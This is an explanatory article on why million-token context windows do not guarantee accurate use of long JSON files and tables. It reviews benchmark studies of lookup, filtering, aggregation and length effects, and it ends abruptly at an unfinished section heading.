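# Why a large context window does not guarantee that a language model can use long structured inputs

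## What a context window measures and what structured data demands

A large language model continues text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. The model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts in one request, usually counting its own output as well. The leading commercial models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, enough for several long novels or a fair-sized database export. But the size of the window does not measure how much of the input the model can use. This matters a good deal for structured data, such as JSON and tables, whose meaning depends on explicit fields and nesting or on rows and columns.

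### What counts toward the window

A token can be as short as the letter "z" or as long as a whole word such as "cat", according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, and long words are split into several tokens. For its Gemini models, Google estimates about four characters per token, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens, so a million tokens is about 600,000 to 800,000 words. Page estimates are rougher. Google equates a million tokens with 1,500 pages, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 2,500 per million. These figures are for prose, and data files use up tokens faster because of their digits, quotation marks and brackets.

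The user's document also has to share the window. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, lists the other contents as the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), the conversation so far, retrieved text, the results of tool calls, the current request and the response. If a model has a limit of 8,192 tokens and the application reserves 1,500 for the answer, the input can be at most 6,692. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the reasoning a model writes before its answer takes up space too.

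The software around the model determines what happens to an input that is too long. Some systems reject it, some summarize the older parts, and some silently cut off the beginning. Raschka warns against silent cutting because it can remove an instruction or the first definition in a document. The damage would be harder to notice in a list of sales. The first few hundred sales would be missing, and any total would be too low.

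### How a transformer reads its input

Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and tracks each token's position. The starting vector depends only on the token, so "refunded" starts with the same numbers on line 12 of a file as on line 1,900.

The model uses attention to tell the two apart. In each of its many layers, it compares the current token with the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into attention weights (shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1), and blends information from the earlier tokens into the current token's vector in those proportions. The vector for "refunded" can therefore reflect which order the shop refunded. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

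In a layer with full attention, the model can use any earlier token in the window when processing the current one. It keeps the intermediate results for every earlier token in memory, so it does not have to reprocess the whole input for each new word. Raschka describes some models that save computation with layers that attend only to the most recent tokens, though other layers placed among them can restore access to the full sequence. So when a model fails to use a record well inside its window, the cause is usually something other than a lack of access to that record.

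Each full-attention layer makes on the order of *T*² comparisons for a sequence of *T* tokens, or about ten billion for 100,000 tokens and about a trillion for a million. Training on long sequences also takes more memory, so developers have a reason to do much of the training on shorter ones.

### Four lengths that belong to one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. People often confuse these two figures with each other and with two others that Anthropic does not list there.

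One million tokens is the length that the software accepts, and even that limit depends on the product. On paid plans, Anthropic gives Fable 5 a window of 500,000 tokens in its chat application and 1 million in Claude Code, its programming tool. As of April 2026, Google's Gemini app offered 32,000, 128,000 or 1 million tokens, depending on the user's subscription.

The maximum output limits how much the model can write in one reply, and it normally counts toward the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000, so the input and output limits add up exactly to the window. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on November 17, 2026, has the same three limits, according to a software directory's listing, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows that the company also kept its two figures for the next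 Fable model.

Google's models vary more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes an August 2026 model with a window of up to 1 million tokens and an output limit of 64,000. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026) reports a maximum output of 1,048,576 tokens for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Its input, reasoning and output share one window of a million tokens, so a long input leaves less room for the reply.

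Training length is the length of the sequences a model was trained on, which can differ from the length it accepts. Developers split or pack training documents into sequences, and the model learns to predict each token from the earlier tokens in the same sequence, so it cannot learn connections to text in another sequence. A developer can later raise the accepted length by changing a configuration value or rescaling how the model represents position. The model will then run on longer inputs, but Raschka points out that it may still find and combine information poorly beyond the lengths it learned to handle. Neither Anthropic's specification for Fable 5 nor OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra includes training lengths, so a customer cannot tell from them how much of the million-token range the training covered.

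The effective context length is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. It changes with the task, so a specification cannot give it as a single number. Raschka would test separately whether a model can find a single fact anywhere in the input, combine evidence from distant passages, and obey an instruction from the start after a long stretch of text. Raschka would also test what the model does when two passages repeat or contradict each other. A model may manage one of these tasks at a length where it fails another.

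Anthropic, which sells models with large context windows, tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". It also reports that its models lead on long-context retrieval tests. Both can be true, because a model can be the best available at long inputs and still do worse on them than on short ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that usable context is far smaller than the nominal window and grows more slowly. It attributes this to training, the encoding of position and the way attention spreads over many tokens. Its example was a window of 128,000 tokens, so it gives reason to expect some gap in million-token models but does not measure how large that gap is today.

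### JSON, and a file of 2,000 orders

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data. Curly braces enclose an object, a set of named fields with their values. Square brackets enclose an array, an ordered list of values. A value can be text, a number, true, false, null, or another object or array, so structures can be nested. People paste JSON into conversations with a model, and a good deal of it also arrives as tool output, the text that an external program returns to the model that called it.

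Here is one order from an imaginary online shop:

```json
{"id": 1042, "status": "refunded", "total": 618.50, "items": [{"name": "desk lamp", "qty": 1}, {"name": "bulb", "qty": 4}]}
```

The order has an identifier, a status, a total in dollars and a nested list of items, each with a name and a quantity. It comes to roughly 50 tokens, though the exact count depends on the model.

Consider an array of 2,000 such orders, with identifiers from 1001 to 3000. Each order is a record, one entry in a structured input, and every record has the same fields in the same sequence. The array is about 100,000 tokens long, a tenth of Claude Fable 5's window. It would fit in the context window of the Gemini app's middle tier but not its lowest. Google warns that replies can miss details when an input exceeds the window, especially when the question requires attention to many details scattered through large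 files. A million-token window removes this overflow risk for the 2,000 orders, because the user can paste in the whole file and every token will reach the model.

### Four questions about the orders

Suppose that the shop refunded 160 of the 2,000 orders in full, that 40 of those were for more than 500 dollars, and that exactly one customer bought a brass doorstop.

| Question | Kind | Records that make up the answer | Records to check |
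|---|---|---|---|
| What is the status of order 1042? | Lookup | 1 | 1, once found |
| Which refunded orders were above 500 dollars? | Filtering | 40 | 2,000 |
| What do the refunded orders add up to? | Aggregation | 160 | 2,000 |
| Which order contains the brass doorstop? | Following the nesting | 1 | Up to 2,000 |

The lookup question needs about 50 of the file's 100,000 tokens. The difficult part is finding the right 50, because the other 1,999 records have the same form and many have an identifier that differs by a single digit. Once the model has found order 1042, it can ignore the other records.

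Filtering allows no such shortcut, because any of the 2,000 orders might qualify and the model has to consider them all. It also has to check that both conditions hold within the same record. A refunded order for 80 dollars next to a delivered order for 900 puts the word "refunded" near a large number, but neither order belongs in the answer. Aggregation requires the model to consider every order too, to find the 160 refunds, and then to add their amounts correctly.

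The doorstop question resembles a lookup in that a single record answers it, but the user wants the order's identifier, not the item's name. The name is in an object, inside an array, inside the order, and the identifier is at the other end of the record. In the sample order above, the word "bulb" is about 40 tokens from its own order's identifier. If order 1043 follows, its identifier is only about a dozen tokens from "bulb". The nearest identifier would then belong to the wrong order, and only the brackets show where one record ends and the next begins.

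Questions that require a complete pass over the file demand much higher accuracy on each order than lookups do. A reader who judges each order correctly 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get one lookup in a thousand wrong. On the filtering question, the same reader's chance of judging all 2,000 orders correctly is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5 percent. To get the entire list right 95 percent of the time, the reader could make only about one error in 39,000 judgments. Real models need not check orders one by one, and their errors are probably not independent, so these figures don't predict how any particular system will perform. But they show why an excellent score on lookups is weak evidence of how well a model can filter or aggregate the same file.

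A model could in principle work more carefully by writing out every order as it goes, but the output limit restricts this. Copying all 2,000 orders would take about 100,000 tokens. Anthropic counts written reasoning as output, so Fable 5 would have about 28,000 of its 128,000 tokens left for everything else. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a limit of 64,000, could not finish the copy in one reply. Short notes on each order would use far fewer tokens, but the model would still have to read every record correctly to write them.

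### Why the gist is not enough

Missing part of a long prose document often does less harm, because the text repeats its main points. A company report about a bad year will probably mention the rise in refunds in its summary, again in the chapter on sales, and perhaps in a chart caption. A reader who skipped a third of the report would most likely still know that refunds rose, and why. Many of the questions people ask about long documents, such as what a report concludes or what its author recommends, can also be answered from any of several passages.

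This is a difference of degree, since missing a passage in some prose can matter as much as missing a record in a database. Raschka gives the example of a contract with definitions spread across it, where leaving out passages can destroy a relationship that the reader needs. But nearly everything in the file of orders is like that, because no order repeats or implies the contents of another. If a model misses order 1742, it can't recover the contents from the other 1,999, and if that order was a refund of 730 dollars, the total will be 730 dollars too low.

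The gist of the file is that most orders went through and about one in twelve ended in a refund. A sample of 200 records would be enough to estimate the refund rate to within a few percentage points and the total refunded roughly. It would not be enough to list all 40 large refunds, and it would show the status of order 1042 or identify the order with the doorstop only if it happened to include the right record.

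## What happens when models read large JSON objects and tables

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) uses real data for the same kinds of question as the imaginary 2,000 orders. The data are JSON responses from six online services that cover hotels, hotel rooms, car rentals, airplane seats, shoes and company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers wrote 50 question templates, each with a short program that computes the right answer. Filling in the templates gave 1,298 questions: 580 lookups, 394 filtering questions and 324 aggregation questions.

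The responses average 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the service, or roughly 6,000 to 18,500 tokens. All 15 models in the study accept about 65,000 tokens or more, and the researchers left out the largest responses so that the rest would fit. About a fifth of the responses they collected were too large for a window of 65,000 tokens, and one in twenty were too large for a window of 128,000. Thirteen of the models have downloadable weights, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All 15 came out before October 2025, so none is close to the best available today.

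### Lookups succeed where filtering fails

In the simplest version of the test, the prompt contained the whole response, a question, and an instruction to reply with only the answer. In a typical lookup, the model had to find how many rooms of a certain type a hotel had left. For a filtering question, it might have to find which hotels offer free parking, or which forms of a given type a company filed in 2016.

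GPT-4o answered 91 percent of the lookups correctly, but only 44 percent of the filtering questions and 46 percent of the aggregation questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95, 42 and 60 percent. So a model that can find almost any single value in a file may still fail more than half of the questions that ask it to list the entries that meet a condition. We would expect this pattern if filtering requires a correct judgment on every record, but the scores alone don't prove that this is the cause.

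Some of the other scores are harder to interpret because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer, apart from differences such as capitalization, rounding and list order. A model that found the right value but gave it inside a paragraph got no credit. One version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,044 characters on about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged 6 characters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on the filtering questions but beat GPT-4o on aggregation, so the zero looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than with its reading. Strict scoring doesn't explain all the errors, though. When Kate and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer meant the right thing, a method they consider too lenient, every model still stayed well below 90 percent overall.

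### When the model writes a program instead

The researchers also had each model write a Python function to extract the answer, which a computer then ran on the response. The prompt still included the whole response, so the model could see how the data looked. But it only had to work out where the relevant fields were and what their values looked like, and the program did the rest. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

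| Model | Lookup, direct | Lookup, code | Filtering, direct | Filtering, code | Aggregation, direct | Aggregation, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4 | 72.6 | 44.4 | 63.7 | 46.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.8 | 65.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90.3 | 80.9 | 32.2 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 84.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.9 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 58.3 | 88.6 |

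Writing code gave better results than answering directly for 14 of the 15 models on filtering and for 13 on aggregation. On lookups, direct answers did better for 10 of the 15, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost 30 points lower with code. A program helps little when the answer is a single value that the model can already see, and it introduces new ways to fail, such as treating a piece of text as a number. Four of the five models that did better with code on lookups had scored 3 percent or less on direct filtering, so code may have helped them mostly because their direct answers were badly formatted.

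Across all questions, code scored highest for 12 of the 15 models according to the detailed scores, though Kate and colleagues report 13. They give GPT-4o's best result as 77 percent, but gpt-oss-120b had the highest score in the study, 83 percent, with code and a schema (a description of the fields, types and nesting without the values).

Adding a schema raised the code scores of 14 of the 15 models, by up to 12.6 points, and barely changed the other model's score. It was much less useful for direct answers. GPT-4o's score fell from 65.8 to 64.4 percent, and most of the other models also did slightly or considerably worse. A schema helps with writing code because it shows which path leads to a field, but it doesn't reduce the number of records a model has to read to answer directly.

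A schema also cannot entirely replace the data. The models wrote their best code when they could see the full response, their next best with a shortened version that kept one sample entry from each list, and their worst with only the schema. For example, a schema may state that a price is text without showing that every price starts with "USD". If the model has not seen one of these prices, its program will fail when it tries to add them.

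In another experiment, Kate and colleagues told the models to reason step by step and gave credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in the output. Direct answers beat code for 8 of the 15 models on filtering and 10 on aggregation, compared with 6 and 5 without the instruction to reason. This scoring favors long answers, since a model that mentions many numbers may mention the right one by accident. But the results suggest that direct answers did worse in the first experiment partly because the models were asked to answer immediately. Current models usually reason before they reply, so the gap between reading and coding may be smaller for them than the table indicates.

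Models can also answer less accurately when they write code than when they reason in words. *RUST-BENCH* (Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2025) has 7,966 questions about 2,031 tables that mix ordinary fields with paragraphs of prose. Each row describes a US research grant, with its abstract, or a professional basketball game, with a written summary. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 47 percent of the questions about grants correctly when it reasoned in words, and 18 percent when it wrote a program. All four general-purpose models in the comparison had their lowest exact-match scores when they wrote programs.

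A short program cannot easily work out from a paragraph which team won or who scored the most points. When the researchers moved the information in 100 basketball tables into explicit columns, programs did better for every model they compared except Llama 3.3 70B, which did about equally well on both versions. The prompt may also have contributed. Its worked example begins with attendance figures typed into the program by hand. A model that followed the example would have had to read and copy every value itself, leaving only the arithmetic to the program, whereas in the test by Kate and colleagues the program read the data.

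### Longer files, lower scores

To test the effect of length, Kate and colleagues merged records from the responses into JSON objects of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the objects grew, with drops ranging from 7 percent for GPT-4o to 91 percent for Mistral-large. The researchers do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the starting score, but either way Mistral-large ended with at most 9 percent of its answers correct. GPT-4o's result shows that even a model from 2024 could keep most of its accuracy at 80,000 tokens on this task.

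At that length, the researchers also moved the record that held the answer through eight positions. The models tended to do best when that record came late in the object, an effect known as recency bias. Moving the record changed accuracy by 5 percent for GPT-4o and 75 percent for Mistral-large. With a model like Mistral-large, whether a user gets the right answer about an order could depend mostly on how the shop sorted the file.

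Abhyankar and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all got steadily worse as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens. The decline steepened somewhere between 35,000 and 50,000 tokens. The largest tables were still well inside the models' context windows, which typically hold 128,000 tokens or more.

This is weaker evidence about length than the merged objects provide, because the short and long tables are different tables with different questions. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) shows how much such differences can affect accuracy. Across its three sets of table questions, accuracy did not fall steadily with size, and the smallest tables had surprisingly low scores. Among the questions about the smallest tables, 31 percent came from the hardest set and only 20 percent from an easier set with 91 percent accuracy. The merged objects avoid this problem, but a longer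 object also contains more records that resemble the right one. Neither study can therefore show whether length itself or the added difficulty causes the decline.

An older experiment shows more clearly how much the task matters. *NEEDLE THREADING* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) tested models on JSON objects made of key-value pairs. Every key and value was a random 32-character identifier, so a model could not guess the answers from their meaning. The simplest task was to give the value for one key. In the second, the model had to give the values for several keys at once, and in the third, the values of all keys that contained a marked character, such as an asterisk. In another task, the value of one pair was the key of the next, and the model had to follow this chain to its last value. A business database has such chains when an order names a customer, the customer's record names a region,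 and the region's record names a manager.

They then calculated each model's effective context length for each task, setting the required accuracy at 75 percent. They measured it in characters, because different models split the same identifiers into different numbers of tokens. The results for three leading models of the time, in thousands of characters, were as follows:

| Model | Stated limit | One named key | Ten named keys | Ten marked keys | Chain of five steps |
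|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 214 | 214 | 214 | 14 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 309 | 169 | 309 | 121 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,472 | 315 | 430 | 220 | 0 |

The figures for one key are for the worst position in the file, so they can be lower than the figures for ten keys. A zero means the model did not reach 75 percent even on short inputs.

GPT-4o could return ten values from anywhere in its window if the question named the ten keys. When it had to find the ten keys marked with an asterisk, its effective length fell to 7 percent of the window. Both tasks return ten values, but the model can search for a named key, whereas it has to examine every key to find the marked ones. Asking for every refunded order, rather than for ten orders by number, poses a similar problem, although the word "refunded" is probably easier to notice than an asterisk in a random string.

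Chains were harder still. Each step depends on the one before, so a single mistake leads to a wrong final value. Most models, with the exception of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did much better when each link came later in the file than the previous one. The prompts asked for only the final value, so the models could not write down the intermediate keys. All of these models are now more than two years old, and their scores are best treated as historical. Still, the scores show that the same model can have effective lengths as different as 214,000 and 7,000 characters on the same kind of file.

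### Finding a cell by its row and column

Models also fail on tables that are not long. The usual test of a long context window is to hide one unusual sentence, the "needle", in a large amount of unrelated text and ask the model about it. *NEEDLEINATABLE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test to tables by treating every cell as a possible needle. It contains 287,000 questions about individual cells in 750 tables, mostly from Wikipedia, statistical reports and company reports. The longest prompts exceed 100,000 tokens, but 80 percent have fewer than about 4,200.

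There are two kinds of question. A locating question gives a position, such as the third row and fourth column, and asks what the cell contains. A lookup question describes the cell in words, as in "What is the result on 20 August 1960?". A person could answer either kind by finding the right cell in the table, without any calculation.

| Model | Locating, percent correct | Lookup, percent correct |
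|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 81.0 |

A lookup question contains words that also appear in the table. If it asks for the result on a certain date, the model can find the row with that date and read the entry in the "result" column. A locating question gives only a row and column number, so the model has no words to match. Because ordinary tables do not number their rows, it has to count the rows and then the columns, in text where only line breaks and separators mark the grid.

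Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention weights of several models and found two patterns. In the "multi-slash" pattern, a cell's tokens attend mostly to earlier cells in the same column. Because the text runs row by row, these cells come at regular intervals, so the attention to them appears as parallel diagonal lines on a plot of the weights. In the "local-triangle" pattern, a cell's tokens attend to nearby cells in the same row, especially the first, which names the row. Together, the patterns connect a cell to its column heading and row label, which are needed for a lookup by keyword, but they don't provide a count of rows. This is a plausible explanation of the gap, but the researchers observed the weights without altering them, so the models may find their answers in some other way.

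Larger tables made it harder for the models to locate data. The researchers cut tables down to fixed sizes, from 8 rows by 8 columns to 32 by 32. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50 percent on the smallest tables to 17 percent on the largest, which have only 1,024 cells. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, fell from 73 to 51 percent, with a dip to 38 percent at 24 by 24. There were only 15 tables of each size, which may explain some of the unevenness. The models did best on the first and last rows and worst in the middle. In the merged JSON objects, accuracy was highest for late records, so the effect of position evidently depends on the model and the task.

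The lookup scores are also lower than the way the questions were chosen would suggest. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those for which it found the intended cell when they combined several of its attempts. In the test, it still answered only 68 percent of a sample correctly. Formatting may explain some of the errors, but the result is also consistent with a model that often finds the right cell but not reliably, so a user who asks only once may get a wrong answer.

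The table's notation also mattered, mainly for locating cells. On tables with several levels of headings, DeepSeek-R1 located 72 percent of the cells in Markdown, which separates cells with vertical bars, and 10 percent in HTML, the markup language of web pages. Its lookup scores on the same kind of table were nearly equal, at 86 and 85 percent. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) reports that the differences between Markdown and HTML are within the margin of error for most models, possibly because the questions in its four sets are about what tables mean and do not ask for cells by number.

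Training can help models read tables. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 12,000 practice questions about cells, with worked solutions, and trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on them. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the cell questions and by 14.6 points on four other sets of table questions, which ask for calculations and fact-checking as well as lookups. The researchers conclude that harder work with tables builds on perceiving individual cells.

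The numbers only partly support this. Locating barely improved, from 9.5 to 10.8 percent for Qwen and from 6.2 to 8.4 percent for Llama, so a better grasp of the grid seems unlikely to explain the much larger gains elsewhere. The models may have learned more from the worked solutions, which go through a table step by step. Qwen's accuracy on one fact-checking set fell from 70 to 61 percent. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) has since pursued a related idea, using reinforcement learning on table data to improve how models reason over long inputs in general.

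### Four kinds of error

The mistakes in these studies fall mostly into four kinds, each of which could occur in the file of 2,000 orders:

| Error | Example from a test | What it would mean for the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The floor area of a different type of hotel room | The status of order 1043, given as that of order 1042 |
| Missed records | A gap in time worked out from one entry, though others also qualified | A list with 37 of the 40 large refunds |
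| Wrong arithmetic | Room rates compared incorrectly with a limit of 112.89 dollars | The right 160 refunds with the wrong total |
| Lost nesting | The last airport of a journey, given as the end of its first flight | The brass doorstop, assigned to the next order |

The first, third and fourth examples come from Kate and colleagues, who examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B and described further cases in the other models. A value taken from the wrong record is easy to overlook because it is real and has the right form. Models make a similar mistake within a single record when its fields have similar names. One hotel service returns a room's name in three fields with different contents, "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", and models often took the value from the wrong one.

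Missed records are the main danger in filtering, but a model can read a table correctly and still leave records out of its answer. Abhyankar and colleagues sorted 100 errors made by Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 20 cases, the model failed to retrieve the right information from the table. In another 22, it misread the table or the scope of the question, which led it to miscount or to ignore rows that qualified. In 31 cases, the largest group, the answer contradicted the model's own reasoning or rested on incomplete reasoning. In one of these, the model correctly identified two types of grant but reported only one. The user would see an incomplete list and could not tell that the model had found the missing item. The other 27 answers were incomplete or had the wrong form, such as a sum where the question called for separate figures.

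Code removes arithmetic errors most completely. A program that finds the room rates compares each one with 112.89 exactly. All 15 models tested by Kate and colleagues scored higher on aggregation than on filtering when they wrote code without a schema. With a schema, gpt-oss-120b got 97 percent of the aggregation questions right but only 68 percent of the filtering questions, perhaps because a program that applies the wrong condition reliably returns a wrong list.

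The airport example shows how a model can confuse fields at different levels of nesting. A traveler flies from Munich to Stockholm and changes planes in Helsinki. The JSON has an "arrivalAirport" field for the whole journey, set to Stockholm, and one for each flight, set to Helsinki for the first. When asked where flight 1406, the first flight, arrives, the model gave the journey's value, Stockholm, instead of Helsinki.

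Questions can also combine conditions from different levels of a JSON object. *HYVE* (2026) includes an example from a network monitoring system, where the model must find a test of a certain type that concerns the application SharePoint and runs from San Francisco. The type is a field of the test, while the location belongs to one of the machines in a list inside the test. If the model takes "San Francisco" from a neighboring test, it will return a result based on conditions that are each met, but not all by the same test.

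Kate and colleagues found no clear relationship between nesting depth and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. Repeated field names may matter more than depth. In another experiment, the researchers used the programs behind the correct answers to strip each response down to the parts that the question needed. The average response shrank from about 61,000 characters to 5,000, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. The surrounding data had therefore hurt accuracy, but the experiment can't identify which feature of the data was responsible, because the shorter responses had fewer records, fewer similar fields and a simpler structure. Stripping responses this way isn't a practical remedy, since it requires knowing in advance how to find the answer.

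Models are poor at recognizing when the data doesn't contain the answer to a question. Abhyankar and colleagues included 504 unanswerable questions and gave credit only if the model declined to answer. Even when it reasoned step by step, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer only 52 percent of these questions about basketball tables and 27 percent of those about tables of grants. If a user asks about an order that doesn't exist, a model of this kind might well report the status of a different order.

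### What newer models still get wrong

The four main studies so far tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the simplest failures have since become rare. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 data structures, which are ways programs organize information. Two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no mistakes on the array tasks, which included finding, inserting and deleting items.

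The same models had trouble with more complicated structures. A priority queue is a list from which the most urgent item always leaves first, and both models answered only about half of the questions about it correctly. On a set of especially complex structures, the best of the 13 models scored 0.46 out of 1. The inputs in the main test contain only 5 to 30 items or operations, so file size has little to do with these failures. Many of the tasks also demand more than reading a finished JSON object, because the model must track a structure as it changes. Still, the results confirm that models can have difficulty keeping track of how items are related even when the items are close together.

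Models can lose track of nesting when they write JSON as well as when they read it. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) tested two fairly small recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on nested shipping data in which customers' orders contain shipments, shipments contain packages, and packages have addresses. In the standard condition, each model had to produce 72 JSON objects of 48, 64 or 96 records each, for a total of 4,992 records. Every object was valid JSON, but Qwen left out 16 records and misplaced 9 in the structure, while Gemma left out 17 and misplaced 1.

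That is an error rate of half a percent or less, far below the rates in the older reading tests, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. Such errors would still matter in practice, because the software that receives the object finds nothing wrong with its brackets and commas and may send a package to the wrong address. At the same rate, an object with 2,000 records would contain roughly seven to ten errors.

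*TreeAgent* (2026) tests models on JSON, HTML, JavaScript code and YAML, a notation common in configuration files. For each format, it has eight tasks at eight lengths, with 50 examples of each combination. Each task appears equally often at each length, so a harder mix of questions can't be mistaken for an effect of length, as it could be in the groups of tables that *TABQAWORLD* examined.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) provides the most demanding evidence on current models. It contains 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, along with the complete spreadsheet files that the requests refer to. The files hold 2.18 million filled cells, an average of about 31,000 per request. The models worked as agents with spreadsheet tools, so they did not have to read the cells directly. In November 2026, the best of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met all the requirements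 in 38.3 percent of its attempts. The median was 19.3 percent.

These scores don't measure how often a model misread the data, since an agent can also fail by misunderstanding the request or choosing the wrong method. But they do show that large workbooks are still hard for agents with tools. When a request calls for a set of items, the agent has to find all of them and include nothing else, as it would when listing refunded orders. An attempt fails if it misses even one requirement. Each request has about 11 requirements, so an agent that met each of them 92 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 39 percent of its attempts.

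## Tests that isolate the effect of length, and how the newest models score

When accuracy falls as a data file grows, length may not be the cause, because files usually grow by gaining records. Each new record is another wrong candidate for a lookup and another case to judge for a filtering question, which makes the task harder.

The reader imagined earlier, who judges each order correctly 99.9 percent of the time, has a 13.5 percent chance of filtering all 2,000 orders without a mistake. The chance would be 82 percent for 200 orders and 98 percent for 20. This decline comes entirely from the number of orders, because the reader judges the last order as accurately as the first. On a graph, however, it could look the same as the decline of a reader who loses track of long inputs.

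Statisticians call this a confound, meaning that two possible causes change together, so the results don't show which one is responsible. Researchers try to separate them by keeping the question and the evidence the same and adding only filler, text that does not change the answer. The kind of filler can also affect accuracy. In Latent List, a test described in *Context Rot* by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, a model works out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the input with extra operations that canceled each other out lowered accuracy more than padding it with print statements, which don't change the list. A model still has to follow the operations that cancel out, so they add work as well as length.

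### Moving the evidence away from the question

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to make the evidence as easy as possible to find. They took short problems that most models solve well and split each one into a question and the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence in one piece at the start of the input and the question at the end, with unrelated text in between.

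The researchers used four kinds of problem. Three came from existing benchmarks: school mathematics from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU, and short programming tasks from HumanEval. The researchers made the fourth kind themselves. It gives the model the values of 50 variables and asks it to add up three of them. This resembles a small data question that takes three lookups and one sum.

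Separate runs checked whether the models could find the evidence. The models had to recite it and the question exactly as they appeared in the input, and any difference counted as a failure. This part of the study used two small downloadable models, Llama 3.1 8B, with a window of 128,000 tokens, and Mistral 7B, with a window of 32,000.

The first filler was a collection of essays. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as it did with the short versions. Its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2 percent (apparently percentage points, judging by the study's other figures). Even if all 30 imperfect recitations had led to wrong answers, they would explain only three points of that loss.

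Much of the loss in accuracy on the variable sums had occurred by about 7,000 tokens. At that length, Llama's accuracy had fallen 59 points from 96 percent, while its rate of exact recitation had fallen only 8 points. Mistral's accuracy had fallen 44 points from 68 percent, and its recitation rate had fallen 2 points.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. In one example, the evidence included x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, and the model had to find x3 = x2 + 46. It answered 146 when the input was short. With 25,000 spaces in the middle, it wrote that x2 was 100, then that it did not have the value of x2 and could not find the answer.

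Blank space generally did less harm than essays, but scores still fell. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on the variable sums and Mistral lost 30 on GSM8K. The smallest loss on any task was about 7 points. When the researchers moved the spaces to the front, so that the evidence came directly before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

In the last version, they masked the filler, which means that they changed the attention calculation so that the model could not use those tokens at all. The evidence and the question kept the positions they would have had with the filler between them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

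| Problems | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Llama lost 50 points on the programming tasks with masked filler, but only 19.4 with unmasked blank space. Distraction can't explain the larger drop, because masking hides the filler from the model. The distance between the evidence and the question is a more likely explanation, although part of the drop may come from masking itself, which creates a long, empty gap unlike anything in ordinary training.

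Du and colleagues conclude that the sheer length of an input can hurt a model. I would narrow this a little.

No version removed both the filler's influence and the distance between the evidence and the question. Masking removed only the filler's influence, and moving the evidence next to the question removed only the distance. Llama and Mistral represent how far apart tokens are, so with both removed, they would do almost the same calculation as on the short input. The loss must therefore come from the filler, the distance, or the two together.

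The recitation test also has a limit. It shows that the model could read the evidence well enough to copy it out when asked. But the model solved the problem in a separate run with different instructions, and it may have overlooked part of the evidence then.

### Models that barely lost anything

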